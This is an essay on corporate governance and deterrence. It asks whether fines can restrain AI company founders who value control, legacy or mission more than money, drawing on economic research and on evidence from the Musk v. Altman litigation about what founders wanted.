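# Governing AI company leaders who want control and legacy more than profit

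## Why penalties assume that leaders want money

Fines, damages, pollution taxes and compulsory insurance are among the main legal means of keeping companies from harming other people, and they all work by making harmful conduct cost money. Legislators who want safer artificial intelligence can use them too. But a single founder can hold most of the votes in a very large AI company and may care a good deal about things that money does not buy. A fine may do little to deter a founder who would give up a fortune to stay in charge.

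Economists call reasons to act other than money non-pecuniary motives. They include the wish for control of a company, public standing, a place in history or the success of a cause. Such motives are normal and need not make a leader reckless. But a regulator who sets a fine is guessing how much the leader minds losing money, and if that guess is badly wrong, the fine may take money from the company and change little else.

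### How a penalty is supposed to work

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker, who first published it in 1968. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) proposed that a person commits an offence when he expects more satisfaction from it than from using his time and resources in some other way. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. They weigh the benefits against the expected penalty, which is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of suffering it. In *No Soul to Damn*, the law professor John Coffee (1981) gave the example of a crime that brings in $1 million and carries a 25% risk of capture. The fine would have to be $4 million for the expected penalty to equal the gain.

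Becker also explained why fines appeal to economists. Imprisonment hurts the prisoner and also costs the public money for guards and buildings. A fine moves money from the offender to everyone else, so society as a whole loses only the expense of collecting it.

Becker's theory allows for people who want more than money, because he counted the income from an offence as "monetary plus psychic", which can include pride, excitement or the pleasure of command. He also converted every punishment into a sum of money so that he could compare them. The cost of a prison sentence, for instance, is the wages the prisoner forgoes plus the value he puts on his lost freedom, and Becker noted that this differs from person to person. A founder's love of control therefore fits the theory, but it is hard to account for when setting a fine. An official can estimate from a company's books what it earned by breaking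 a rule, but not what the founder would have paid for the satisfaction, and a fine that matches only the earnings will be too small.

In Becker's model, a heavier fine makes an offence less attractive only if an extra dollar is worth something to the offender. That is true of nearly everyone, but the next million may be worth so little to someone with $20 billion that he would notice only an enormous fine.

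The argument that fines deter companies assumes that the company's loss reaches the person who makes the decision, and that this person minds losing money. People who propose fines seldom spell out these assumptions.

Coffee doubted that losses reach the right person. He objected to economists who treat a corporation as a "black box" that responds to costs and benefits as one person would, because its managers have their own goals. Suppose a division manager sees a 40% risk that the authorities will catch the company if he breaks a rule, and a 50% risk that his superiors will dismiss him for missing a profit target if he obeys it. He may well break the rule, even if obeying it would be better for the company. Economists answered that a company facing a heavy enough fine would watch its own managers and punish the offenders itself. This answer has some force for division managers, and Coffee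 thought that most corporate crime began at the lower and middle levels. It has very little force for a founder who holds a majority of the votes, because he can dismiss anyone who might watch him.

In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel described that founder's position. They observed that the chief executive of a company with thousands of small shareholders owns little of the business but can be fired, while a majority owner cannot be removed but bears most of any loss. They argued that a founder with a small stake and control of the votes escapes both kinds of discipline. A founder who holds 2% of the shares bears two cents of every dollar the company pays out. Bebchuk and Kastiel were concerned with bad business decisions that hurt investors, but a fine is divided the same way, so the other 98 cents fall on shareholders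 who could not have stopped the offence.

A fine on a company may not hurt its founder at all, because the founder's shares may rise on the day of the fine. Forty years after *No Soul to Damn*, Coffee (2021) wrote that "deterrence requires that someone feel the penalty" and that cash fines now seem mainly to push share prices up, presumably because investors had feared something worse.

The other step is that the decision-maker must mind losing money. A founder who doesn't can still be quite easy to deter. Coffee pointed out in 1981 that a criminal conviction punishes a business executive severely through disgrace, whatever the fine, and that this loss of standing affects a company much less. So an executive who would hardly notice a fine might go to great lengths to avoid a public finding of guilt.

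### Four motives that call for different treatment

Public argument about AI leaders tends to treat their different motives as one. In 2026, a jury found that Elon Musk had waited too long to sue OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. After the verdict, Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* quoted Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance group. He attributed the industry's conduct to power in one comment and to "the corrupting influence of large piles of money" in another. Both explanations may be right, but a fine does far more to address the influence of money than that of power.

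Penalties suit leaders who are motivated by profit. The profit motive can make leaders careless. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, the state whose law governs many large American companies, has warned that companies are rewarded for being first to market with products that may do substantial harm. Strine (2025) added in *Confronting AI's Ethical Mirror Test* that leaders who want to behave well face less scrupulous rivals, and that their own stockholders will press them to keep up. But leaders who care about profit will also take care when carelessness is expensive, so the law can use penalties to influence them.

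Control is the wish to make the decisions oneself. Henry Ford's career shows that this wish can slow a company down as easily as speed it up. Investors controlled the first two car companies he founded. They wanted cars to sell immediately, while he wanted to perfect the design. They closed the first company and replaced him at the second. He kept control of the third, the Ford Motor Company, and built it his way. *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) uses this story to develop a theory of why founders insist on control. In this theory, a founder believes in a plan that outsiders cannot properly judge, and wants to carry it out without having to persuade doubtful investors at each step. The founder expects the plan to make unusually high profits, which all shareholders will divide in proportion to their holdings.

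If Goshen and Hamdani are right, a founder who fights for control may still be seeking more money later, and a large enough fine would still matter to him. Fighting for control is therefore poor evidence by itself that someone is indifferent to wealth. But when such a founder is wrong about a danger, investors have no way to make him stop.

Status and legacy concern how other people see the leader, now and after death. A leader who wants the honour of being first has a reason to skip a test. But the same vanity can make a leader cautious, because nobody wants to be remembered for causing a disaster. There is some evidence that reputation restrains people who control companies. In *Private Benefits of Control* (2002), the economists Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales estimated how much controlling shareholders take for themselves in 39 countries. They found that shareholders take less where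 newspapers circulate widely, and suggested that fear of shame in the press might be part of the reason. They could not confidently separate the causes, because the sample was small and countries with good newspapers also tend to have good courts and good tax collection.

Commitment to a mission is the hardest of the four to interpret. A leader who wants AI to benefit humanity may give up revenue to run a safety test that no law requires. The same leader may also decide that humanity will be worse off if a less principled rival wins, and so see a fine as the price of doing the right thing. Several AI companies have adopted unusual structures, such as control by a nonprofit, to shield their mission from investors who want profits. The law professor Roberto Tallarita accepted the reasoning behind these structures but thought it incomplete, because shielding a board from investors does not settle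 who will hold the board to its mission. A sincere leader who alone decides what the mission requires faces very few checks.

Most leaders presumably have all four motives in some proportion. In ordinary business the motives usually lead to the same decisions, since a successful company brings its founder money, power and admiration. They conflict when prioritizing safety would make the company lose its lead.

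### Votes, profits and the benefits of being in charge

A share in a company gives its holder a claim to part of the firm's income and also a vote, as Grossman and Hart (1987) set out in *One Share/One Vote and the Market for Corporate Control*. Cash-flow rights are a holder's share of the company's profits and value. Control rights are the power to decide, through votes, board seats or the right to appoint directors. Where each share has one vote, shareholders have votes in proportion to their cash-flow rights, but a company can issue some shares with many votes and others with few or none. According to Shill (2023), in *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock*, the Ford family owns about 2% of Ford's equity and has 40% of the votes, while the founders of Snapchat own 9% of its equity and have 99% of the votes.

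Private benefits of control are gains that a controller gets from being in charge and does not share with other shareholders. They include perks, favourable deals with the controller's other businesses and, at the extreme, theft. They also include personal satisfactions. Goshen and Hamdani listed a bigger ego and higher social or political status among the benefits scholars usually have in mind, and *Rethinking Private Benefits of Control* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) mentioned the joy that football supporters and other fans take in voting their shares in a favourite team.

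Grossman and Hart gave an example of what can happen when votes are separated from income. A company is worth 100 under its present managers and would be worth only 3 under a buyer, who would also enjoy private benefits worth 1. If every share has one vote, the buyer needs half the shares. Those shares are worth 50 now but would be worth 1.5 under the buyer, who can therefore pay at most 2.5 for them, including the value of the private benefits. The shareholders have good reason to refuse. If all the votes instead belong to a class of shares with a claim to 1% of the income, that class is worth 1 to its holders. With no rival bidder, the buyer can offer 1.01, and they will accept. The buyer receives income worth 0.03 and private benefits worth 1, for a small gain, while the company loses 97 in value.

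Dyck and Zingales estimated the private benefits of control from 412 sales of controlling blocks between 1990 and 2000, comparing the price per share that the buyer paid with the market price after the announcement. Control was worth 14% of the company's equity on average, ranging from minus 4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. They doubted that satisfaction explained much of this, finding it "hard to justify multimillion dollars premia with the pure pleasure of command", and thought that favourable dealings with the company were the likelier source.

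That doubt is fair for people who sell, but it carries less weight for founders who never do. A sample of sales leaves out founders who value control above any price, and a buyer cannot purchase a founder's pride in having built the company.

Scholars had long argued over whether unequal voting rights are good or bad for investors. Shill examined their effect on people outside the company, which bears directly on AI. A founder whom nobody can overrule may bring the public an invention that nervous investors would have cancelled, or may cause harm that no shareholder vote can prevent. Shill took no position on which is more common.

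### The example company

To test penalties with numbers, this section uses a hypothetical company that builds AI models and is run by its sole founder. The law requires the company to safety-test each new model before releasing it, and the founder is considering releasing one without the test.

| The example company | |
|---|---|
| Value of the company | $1 trillion |
| Revenue | $50 billion a year |
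| Founder's share of the equity | 2% |
| Founder's share of the votes | 51% |
| Company's gain from skipping the test | $0.5 billion |
| What being first is worth to the founder | $0.2 billion of his own money |
| Chance that the authorities catch the company | 50% |

The gap between 2% and 51% is wide but realistic. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that the share structure Snap adopted in 2017 would let its two founders keep control after reducing their combined stake to 2.8%. They also found that more than 30% of the companies with unequal voting rights in their data would allow control with a stake of less than 5%.

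The founder's stake is worth $20 billion. The company's gain of half a billion dollars is about 1% of a year's revenue and belongs to all the shareholders. The $0.2 billion is the most the founder would pay out of his own pocket to have his model come out first, and no other shareholder gets any of it. In Becker's terms, it is psychic income expressed in money. The sum would be the same whether he was motivated by vanity or by an honest belief that the world is safer if his company leads. A real regulator would not know the figure and would have to infer it from what the founder had said and done.

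### Motive, power, instrument

A regulator who wants this founder to run the test should first find out what motivates him, because that determines whether a financial penalty would influence him and, if not, what he would hate to lose instead. The regulator should then find out who can overrule him. A founder who cares nothing for money may still answer to directors or shareholders who do, and a fine on the company can then push them to overrule him. In the example company, the other shareholders have 49% of the votes, so they cannot outvote him.

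A very large fine may lead a company to spend money on hiding offences instead of preventing them, according to a post on NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog. The same post observes that managers seem to particularly dislike outside oversight, such as a government-appointed monitor, and that a fine cannot make use of this dislike. Becker's list of punishments included restrictions on a person's occupation. For a founder who wants above all to stay in charge, such a restriction may be a heavier penalty than any sum the company could pay.

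## What research shows about founders who give up money for control

The threat of being removed from his company will deter a founder more than a fine only if he values being in charge more than the money. To find out how common such founders are, economists have compared founders' earnings with employees' wages, and have looked at what companies were worth before and after their founders gave up control. They have also run experiments in which people put a price on making a decision themselves. Good evidence shows that most people will give up something to be in charge. The evidence that founders give up large sums is weaker than it seemed twenty years ago, and almost none of it comes from studies of billionaires.

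### What founders earn

Hamilton's *Does entrepreneurship pay?* (2000) used a 1984 survey to compare self-employed Americans with employees. Most of the self-employed started out earning less than they would have in a job, and their earnings then grew more slowly. After ten years in business, the gap at the median was 35%. Hamilton found that less able workers moving into self-employment could not explain the gap. He concluded that owners were getting substantial benefits other than money.

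Moskowitz and Vissing-Jørgensen (2002), in *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment*, found that private businesses in the US returned no more than public shares, even though their owners took more risk. They used four rounds of a survey of household wealth between 1989 and 1998, each covering about 4,000 households. Households that owned private businesses had on average 41% of their wealth in them, most of it in a single company that they helped to run, and only about a third of new firms survive for ten years. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jørgensen estimated that, to make up for this risk, owners would need to earn at least 10 percentage points a year more than they could get by spreading their money across the stock market.

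The pleasure of running a business could make up the difference. For the median entrepreneur, that pleasure would have to be worth $460,000 a year, or 143% of the household's annual income, in a calculation that gave more weight to people with larger holdings. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jørgensen thought this might not be unreasonable, and noted that many financial economists give up substantial sums to stay in universities.

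They also considered why someone who doesn't especially value control might accept such a poor deal. Some people like a small chance of an enormous win, as buyers of lottery tickets do. Others misjudge their chances. They cited a survey of entrepreneurs in which 68% thought their business had better odds than others like it, only 5% thought it had worse odds, and a third were certain they would succeed. An owner who is wrongly certain of success expects to have both money and control, so he isn't choosing to give up one for the other.

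The low returns may also have been specific to one period. *Private Equity Premium Puzzle Revisited* (Kartashova, 2014) applied the same method to later surveys and found that private businesses did much better than public shares between 1999 and 2007.

Founders who raise venture capital resemble the leaders of AI companies more than most owners in these surveys do. In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (2010), Robert Hall and Susan Woodward found that these founders received an average of $5.8 million when their companies went public or were sold, but almost three-quarters received nothing and a few received more than a billion dollars. They calculated that a person with an ordinary dislike of risk would find this gamble barely better than a salaried job. People who take it may want to run their own company, but they may equally be drawn by the billion dollars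 or think they are more likely than others to get it.

Many owners say that money was not their main reason for starting a business. Erik Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley reported in 2011 that over half of new owners gave reasons such as flexible hours or being their own boss. In a 1992 census survey that Moskowitz and Vissing-Jørgensen cited, about 21% said their main reason was to be their own boss. These answers are hard to apply to AI companies, because a plumber who wants to choose his own hours has a motive other than money, but that motive has little in common with a wish to decide how a powerful technology develops.

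Tax records pose the most serious challenge to this research. *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship* (Bhandari, Kass and colleagues, 2024) used US tax and social security data from 2000 to 2015, which cover far more people than any survey and do not cut off the highest incomes. It found that people who had tried self-employment earned about the same as employees at age 25, but by age 55 their average income was $134,000, against $79,000 for employees.

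Bhandari and colleagues then looked for people who fit Hamilton's description. They compared people who had been self-employed for at least 12 of the 16 years with employees of the same sex, birth year, education, skills, industry and family situation. Based on reported income, 57% of the self-employed earned less than their peers. But business owners often hide income from the tax authorities, and audits suggest that sole proprietors fail to report more than half of theirs. After the researchers corrected for this, the share earning less fell to 37%, and these people received only 10% of the self-employed group's total income. In the version published in a journal in 2026, Bhandari and colleagues still found only a "limited role for nonpecuniary motives".

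A large minority of long-term owners seem to earn less than they could elsewhere, but they mostly run small businesses. The tax study also largely leaves out founders backed by venture capital. It covers sole proprietors, partners and the owners of one type of corporation that passes its profits directly to them, but these founders usually choose another type. They also make most of their money from the rising value of their shares, which the study does not count as self-employment income.

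Accepting a low income for a year can also be a reasonable way to find out whether a business will work, because a founder can return to a job if it fails and earn more for decades if it succeeds. Dillon and Stanton (2017), in *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, showed that people often move between self-employment and paid jobs in a pattern that suggests they are experimenting. The option to return makes self-employment worth more over a lifetime than a single year's earnings suggest. The economist Gustavo Manso made a similar argument in 2016. This argument explains a young engineer's decision about whether to leave a job much better than it explains why a founder who is already rich refuses to hand over a company.

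Some of the disagreement comes from counting very different people as entrepreneurs. *What the literature says about the earnings of entrepreneurs*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes research that separated self-employed people who had incorporated their businesses from those who had not. The incorporated owners tended to be able risk-takers who had done well as employees and earned substantially more after leaving their jobs. The others had often been poorly paid before they started. The incorporated owners more closely resemble technology founders, and they do not appear to have sacrificed income.

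### What control costs a company

A founder who earns more than an employee still gives up money for control if he would have become richer by letting someone else take over. Lew Cirne faced this choice at Wily Technology, a software company he founded in 1997. He raised two large rounds of venture capital and gave the investors three of the five board seats. The board then replaced him as chief executive, and his successor sold the company for $375 million in 2006. Cirne admitted that he could not have achieved this himself, but he regretted the decisions that had led to his replacement.

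Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, tested whether Cirne's experience was typical, using surveys of 6,130 American technology and life sciences startups from 2005 to 2012. The median company had 26 employees and had raised $7 million. Wasserman gave each company one point for founder control if a founder was still chief executive and another if the founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. He then compared these scores with the companies' valuations at their latest funding round, excluding the money raised in that round.

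Wasserman reported that each additional level of control was associated with a 17.1% to 22.0% lower valuation. The correct range is 14.6% to 18.0%, because his conversion from logarithms gives the gain from giving up a level of control, not the loss from keeping one. At the lower estimate, a company worth $100 million without the extra level would be worth $85.4 million with it, a loss of 14.6%, whereas the rise from $85.4 million back to $100 million is 17.1%.

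Startups differ in ways that no survey records, such as the quality of the original idea, and these differences may affect both a company's value and who runs it. Simply comparing companies that founders control with companies they don't would therefore be misleading. For the lower estimate, Wasserman used the 49% of companies that had answered the survey more than once and compared each company with itself at different times. Economists call this a fixed-effects design. Anything about a company that stays the same cannot explain why its value changes from one survey to the next. Wasserman also adjusted for several things that do change, including the company's age and the experience of the managers it had hired. The higher estimate comes from all the companies, including those that answered only once.

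Founder control was linked to lower company value only from a company's third year onwards. This fits Wasserman's explanation that founders are often the best people to develop a product but lack the skills to build a large business around it. Investors and experienced managers can supply those skills, but they ask for a say in decisions in return.

But a fixed-effects design cannot rule out every other explanation. Suppose a startup's product begins to fail. The valuation falls, and the founder keeps his board seats because no investors want them. In this case the founder has kept control because the company is doing badly. A promising company can also attract investors who insist on seats. Wasserman acknowledged both possibilities and wrote that his tests did not assume that causation ran in one direction.

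Even if founder control reduces a company's value, an overconfident founder will expect the company to be worth more under him than under anyone else. He may also be right that keeping control will make him personally richer. Suppose he owns 60% of a company worth $85 million, a stake worth $51 million. If he lets investors take control, the company will be worth $100 million, but his share will fall to 40%, or $40 million. He is $11 million better off keeping control, although the company is worth $15 million less. Wasserman measured the value of companies and left the value of founders' own stakes to later research, so his figures do not show what any founder gave up.

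Cirne's next company, New Relic, is better evidence of a deliberate choice. He funded it himself for as long as he could. According to Wasserman, he made sure to keep control of the board and remain chief executive, even if that meant giving up greater value. He is only one founder, but a choice like his is more informative than an average because he knew from experience what investors could add and what they might take away.

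### The price of deciding for oneself

Founders may keep control because they enjoy making decisions or because they expect better results when they decide themselves. Company data cannot separate these two motives, but *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) reports an experiment designed to do so. The participants, mostly students in Zurich, played a game in pairs for points that the researchers later exchanged for money.

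One player, the principal, starts with the right to run a project and can hand that right to the other player, the agent. Whoever runs the project chooses between two versions of it. In most of the games, one version pays the principal more and the other pays the agent more. That player also chooses a level of effort, which is the percentage chance that the project will succeed, and is the only one who pays points for it.

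The principal names the lowest effort by the agent at which she would hand over the project, without knowing what effort he has chosen. If his effort reaches her minimum, he takes over. Otherwise, she stays in charge. Her best strategy is to name the level at which she would be equally happy keeping the project or handing it over. If she names a higher one, she may keep a project that she would rather have handed over.

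In one of the ten games, a successful project earns the principal 220 points under her preferred version and 190 under the agent's, while a failed one earns her 100. Suppose she would choose an effort of 60 herself, which costs her 36 points. Keeping the project then gives her a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, an average of 136. If the agent runs it with an effort of 40, she pays nothing and has a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100, which also averages 136. A principal who cared only about her average winnings would therefore set the minimum effort she requires from the agent at 40. If she sets it at 60, she will hand over the project only if doing so would bring her at least 154 points on average, 18 more than she expects from keeping it.

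Those 18 points could be what being in charge is worth to her, or she may prefer one gamble because the two carry different risks. In the second part of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues accounted for risk by having each principal put a price on the gambles that her own choices had created. Each game had produced two gambles, one for keeping the project and one for handing it over at her minimum. The researchers shuffled all twenty and did not tell her where they came from. For each gamble, she named the smallest certain payment she would accept instead of playing it. A computer then drew an offer at random. She received the offer if it was at least as high as her price and played the gamble otherwise, so she could gain nothing by naming a false price.

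During the game, the principal had treated the two gambles in each pair, one from keeping control of the project and one from handing it over, as equally good. If she had cared only about the possible winnings and their risks, she would have given them the same price later. But the 69 principals valued the gambles from handing over the project 16.7% more on average. The sums and odds hadn't changed, and the only thing missing was the right to decide. That right must have made up for the difference during the game, so the 16.7% gap measures how much the principals valued deciding for its own sake.

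Overconfidence is a much weaker objection here than in studies of real companies, because the principals could see the exact chance of success. Bartling and colleagues also checked whether people thought they would be luckier if they acted for themselves. They offered to let the principals pay to roll the dice that settled the gambles, and 91% would pay nothing. The principals who most disliked losing money did not value control more than the others did.

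In half of the games, the researchers doubled all the payoffs and costs. The value players placed on being in charge also roughly doubled, so it behaved like a percentage of the stakes. If it had stayed at a few points, it would hardly matter in a business worth billions.

Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in another laboratory, in Cologne, and again found a gap, this time of 17.0%. They also had pairs of people play the principal together. The gap was only 8.6% in the 21 pairs where both partners were content with how they made decisions, but 38.7% in the nine pairs where at least one partner had felt excluded or had given up. The groups are small, and the researchers sorted the pairs by their answers after the game, so the disagreements may not have caused the difference. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that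 adding people to a board will always make its members more willing to delegate decisions.

It is less clear why people value being in charge. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, ran experiments in France and Japan to distinguish between desires for power, independence from others and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control, and self-reliance was the only significant motive. In Zurich, Bartling and colleagues had found that principals valued making the decision more when their interests agreed with the agent's, which would be surprising if they valued control because they enjoyed imposing their will.

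These findings bear on the choice of penalty. A leader who enjoys power over others may resist any outside authority. One who mainly wants to use his own judgement might accept a fixed safety rule that leaves the remaining decisions to him, but fight hard against a monitor who can overrule him. But students playing for small sums have very little power to enjoy, and neither experiment tested these predictions.

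### Fame and legacy

Research on status has looked at established executives more often than founders. In *Superstar CEOs* (2009), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate compared chief executives who had won prestigious business awards with similar executives who had not. After the awards, the winners' companies performed worse than the others' companies. The winners also received more pay and spent more time on outside activities such as writing books and sitting on other companies' boards. These effects were strongest where shareholders had little power to supervise management.

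Some decline is natural after an award, because people tend to win when their luck is at its best. Comparing winners with similar executives reduces this problem but may not remove it. If the findings are right, a leader who enjoys fame has not necessarily stopped caring about money, since the winners took more of both.

The wish to leave a legacy can make people more generous to those who come after them. In experiments reported in *It's Only a Matter of Time* (2012), Kimberly Wade-Benzoni and colleagues asked people to divide resources between others in the present and others in the future. People usually favour the present, but participants who were prompted to think about death favoured the future, apparently because they wanted to have a lasting effect on other people. A leader with the same wish might take more care over a technology that could harm later generations. But such prompts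 are unreliable, and a large project across many laboratories failed to reproduce another well-known effect of thinking about death. The experiments also gave participants an easy way to help future generations, but people disagree about what would help them in the case of AI.

### From students and small firms to billionaires

The founder of the example company values being first at $0.2 billion, or 1% of his $20 billion stake. If he valued control at 16.7% of his stake, as the average principal did in the Zurich experiment, control would be worth more than $3 billion to him. He would then be very hard to deter with a fine if obeying the law threatened his position more than the fine did. But nobody has tested whether that percentage holds for a stake of $20 billion. The experiment paid participants about 75 Swiss francs each for two to three hours, and the researchers tested only a doubling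 of the stakes. The founder's stake is hundreds of millions of times larger than any prize they offered.

A billionaire might give up far more money for control than a student or a shopkeeper would. An extra dollar matters less to him, and the decisions he controls may matter more, especially if he is directing a technology that he thinks will change history.

However, founders who refuse outside money and experienced managers tend to keep their companies small, so those who end up running large companies may be the ones who were more willing to share control. Investors also screen out founders who put control ahead of money. Wasserman cited a study in which two founders had trouble raising money because venture capitalists thought they cared too little about getting rich. This screening is weaker where shares with unequal voting rights let founders raise money and keep control.

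None of these studies covers a founder deciding whether to skip a safety test. Most concern the decision to start a business or to share power in a young one, where the person deciding bears most of the cost. The founder of the example company bears only 2% of any fine it pays, so he could look indifferent to money even if he would never have accepted a lower income to start a business.

People also differ too much for an average to show what one leader wants. In the Zurich study, 83% of the principals placed a positive value on being in charge, but 16% placed a negative value on it and would have given up money to let someone else decide. A regulator who assumed that every founder resembled the average principal would misjudge many of them, and the error would be serious if the founder ran one of the few companies building the most capable AI models.

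## How to judge what a particular AI company leader wants

A board, a regulator or an attorney general usually has to deal with one leader. That leader's own record is a better guide to what they want than any average across leaders, especially the times they had to choose between money, power and admiration.

An official could ask five questions about the record:

1. What has the leader paid for control?
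2. What has he turned down in order to keep it?
3. What does he do with his wealth?
4. What did he write before he expected anyone else to read it?
5. What does he accept that reduces his own power?

For each answer, the official should note the motive it suggests, then look for another motive that would have led to the same act. If one comes to mind easily, the answer should shift the official's opinion only a little.

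### The evidence from Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made an unusual amount of private material public. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they had broken a commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

The trial ran for three weeks in April and May 2026. The nine jurors, whose verdict was advisory, took two hours to decide that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Axios reported that Musk vowed to appeal. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on the merits, so no court has decided whose account of the founders' motives is right.

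The main witnesses were rivals with much to gain or lose. Musk had started a competing company, xAI, in 2023, and he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). An official should therefore trust documents from 2017 more than what these men said about one another in 2026, but should remember that the two sides chose which documents to publicise.

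### Bargaining for control

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing power. They discussed creating a for-profit company, and Musk wanted most of it. According to DW, Altman told the jury that Musk first suggested 90% of the equity and later accepted less, but always a majority. In September 2017, Musk's go-between Shivon Zilis wrote that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50% to 60%, in a message that OpenAI (2024) later published.

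Musk proposed in an email that he would appoint four directors and that three seats would go to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who later became chief scientist. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. His four votes would be a majority on a board of seven, a third on a board of 12 and a quarter on a board of 16. He called 25% his minimum comfort level.

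Musk said at the trial that initial control made sense for someone providing almost all the money, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders*. He pointed to Tesla, his car company, where he said his stake had fallen from a majority to about 15% (Newsday, 2026). Many investors would have asked for similar control, and someone who let his Tesla stake fall that far is evidently willing to hold less than a majority.

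But Musk's email also included a rule that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two directors could have blocked a newcomer. Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven, so his control would have been temporary only if he chose to give it up. He may not have intended this, and his co-founders would have had the same veto.

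Altman testified that Musk was unwilling to sign a contract promising to give up control later, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). If that is true, it is stronger evidence of what Musk wanted than the size of the stake he sought, because someone who wanted control only at the start would have given up little by making the promise. It is not conclusive, since an investor may reasonably refuse to fix a date for stepping back from a company that barely exists.

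Altman also said that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk replied that he hadn't thought about it much but that maybe he should pass it to his children. This is weak evidence that Musk wanted to found a dynasty. Altman was recalling a conversation from more than eight years earlier while defending a lawsuit, and many owners of family businesses would give the same answer for purely financial reasons.

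Musk was OpenAI's biggest financial backer, and his co-founders risked losing him by refusing his terms. They may have wanted to protect the mission, keep control themselves or avoid giving up most of the equity.

In 2025 Musk made an unsolicited offer of $97 billion for control of OpenAI. The size of the offer doesn't directly show how much he valued control, because the money would also have bought a claim on future profits, and Altman suggested that Musk was only trying to slow down a competitor. To measure the wish for control, an official would need to know how far the price exceeded the financial value of what Musk was buying, which is very hard to estimate for a company whose shares do not trade on a stock market.

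Musk has also demanded at least 25% of the votes at Tesla and threatened to build his AI and robotics products elsewhere if he doesn't get them, according to *SpaceX said to weigh dual-class IPO shares to empower Musk* (Gould and Ludlow, 2026). He said in 2024 that this would not be enough to let him control the company "even if I go bonkers". The figure matches his minimum at OpenAI in 2017, and a demand repeated years later at a different company is better evidence of what a leader wants than a single negotiation. He also proposed a class of Tesla shares with extra votes, which would have increased his power without increasing his share of the profits.

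The threat is less informative, because Musk could carry it out at little cost to himself. Gould and Ludlow put his holding at about 11% of Tesla's shares, less than he said in court. Suppose moving the AI work elsewhere took $10 billion of value from Tesla and gave it to another company. Musk would lose $1.1 billion on his Tesla shares, but he would gain overall if he owned more than 11% of the other company. Accepting Tesla's new pay package wouldn't reveal much either, because it would bring him both money and votes. The package is worth up to $1 trillion and could raise his stake to 25% or more over the next decade.

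### Private writing

On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that Musk's terms could give him absolute control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They reminded Musk that he had said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he had also said he hated the job.

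They were nearly as doubtful about Altman. They did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and said his stated reasons had changed. They also asked how AGI related to his political goals.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he would be a fool paying for them to create a startup. His reply could have come from anger at losing control, or from an objection to giving money to a charity whose leaders might leave and get rich.

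This email was not private for the purposes of the fourth question, because Sutskever and Brockman wanted to change its readers' minds. But they wrote it long before the lawsuit, and they criticised themselves in it. They admitted that they had not pushed harder on control because the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had driven their decisions. An admission like this deserves more weight than an accusation against someone else. It also shows how a desire for money can lead people to hand power to someone who wants it more than they do.

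Brockman's journal is closer to what an official should look for. In September 2017 he wrote that this was the only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). He added that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Quoting only one of these could make Brockman look indifferent to money or greedy, depending on which was quoted.

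Selective quotation was a problem in this case. Musk's lawyers wrote in a court filing that on a call he had insisted OpenAI remain essentially philanthropic. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed a longer extract from notes of that call, in which Musk asked how to change from a nonprofit to a company that was still philanthropic in essence. OpenAI's extracts leave things out too. The two sides also disagreed about what the quotations meant. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. Musk's lawyers presented this as a sign of guilt. OpenAI said it was why Brockman had refused to make Musk a promise he might not keep.

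An official who relies on a private document should obtain all of it and ask both sides to explain it. Even a complete diary may record a mood that was gone by the next morning. Such evidence will probably also become less useful, because executives who watched a lawyer question Brockman about his journal in open court will be more careful about what they write.

### Refusing money and giving it away

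Musk said he turned down equity in OpenAI because he thought it wrong for a nonprofit to have equity holders, and that Altman's offer "felt like a bribe" (Michigan Public, 2026). He may have refused on principle, but a small stake without control may also have had little appeal for him, since he had once asked for a majority. Accepting it would also have made it awkward for him to attack the company or compete with it.

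OpenAI says Musk told his co-founders in 2017 that he didn't care about equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. A goal like that can make a leader care more about money, even though the goal isn't to be rich. Fines may deter such a leader more than they deter most billionaires, because another billion dollars matters a lot to someone who is tens of billions short of the amount required.

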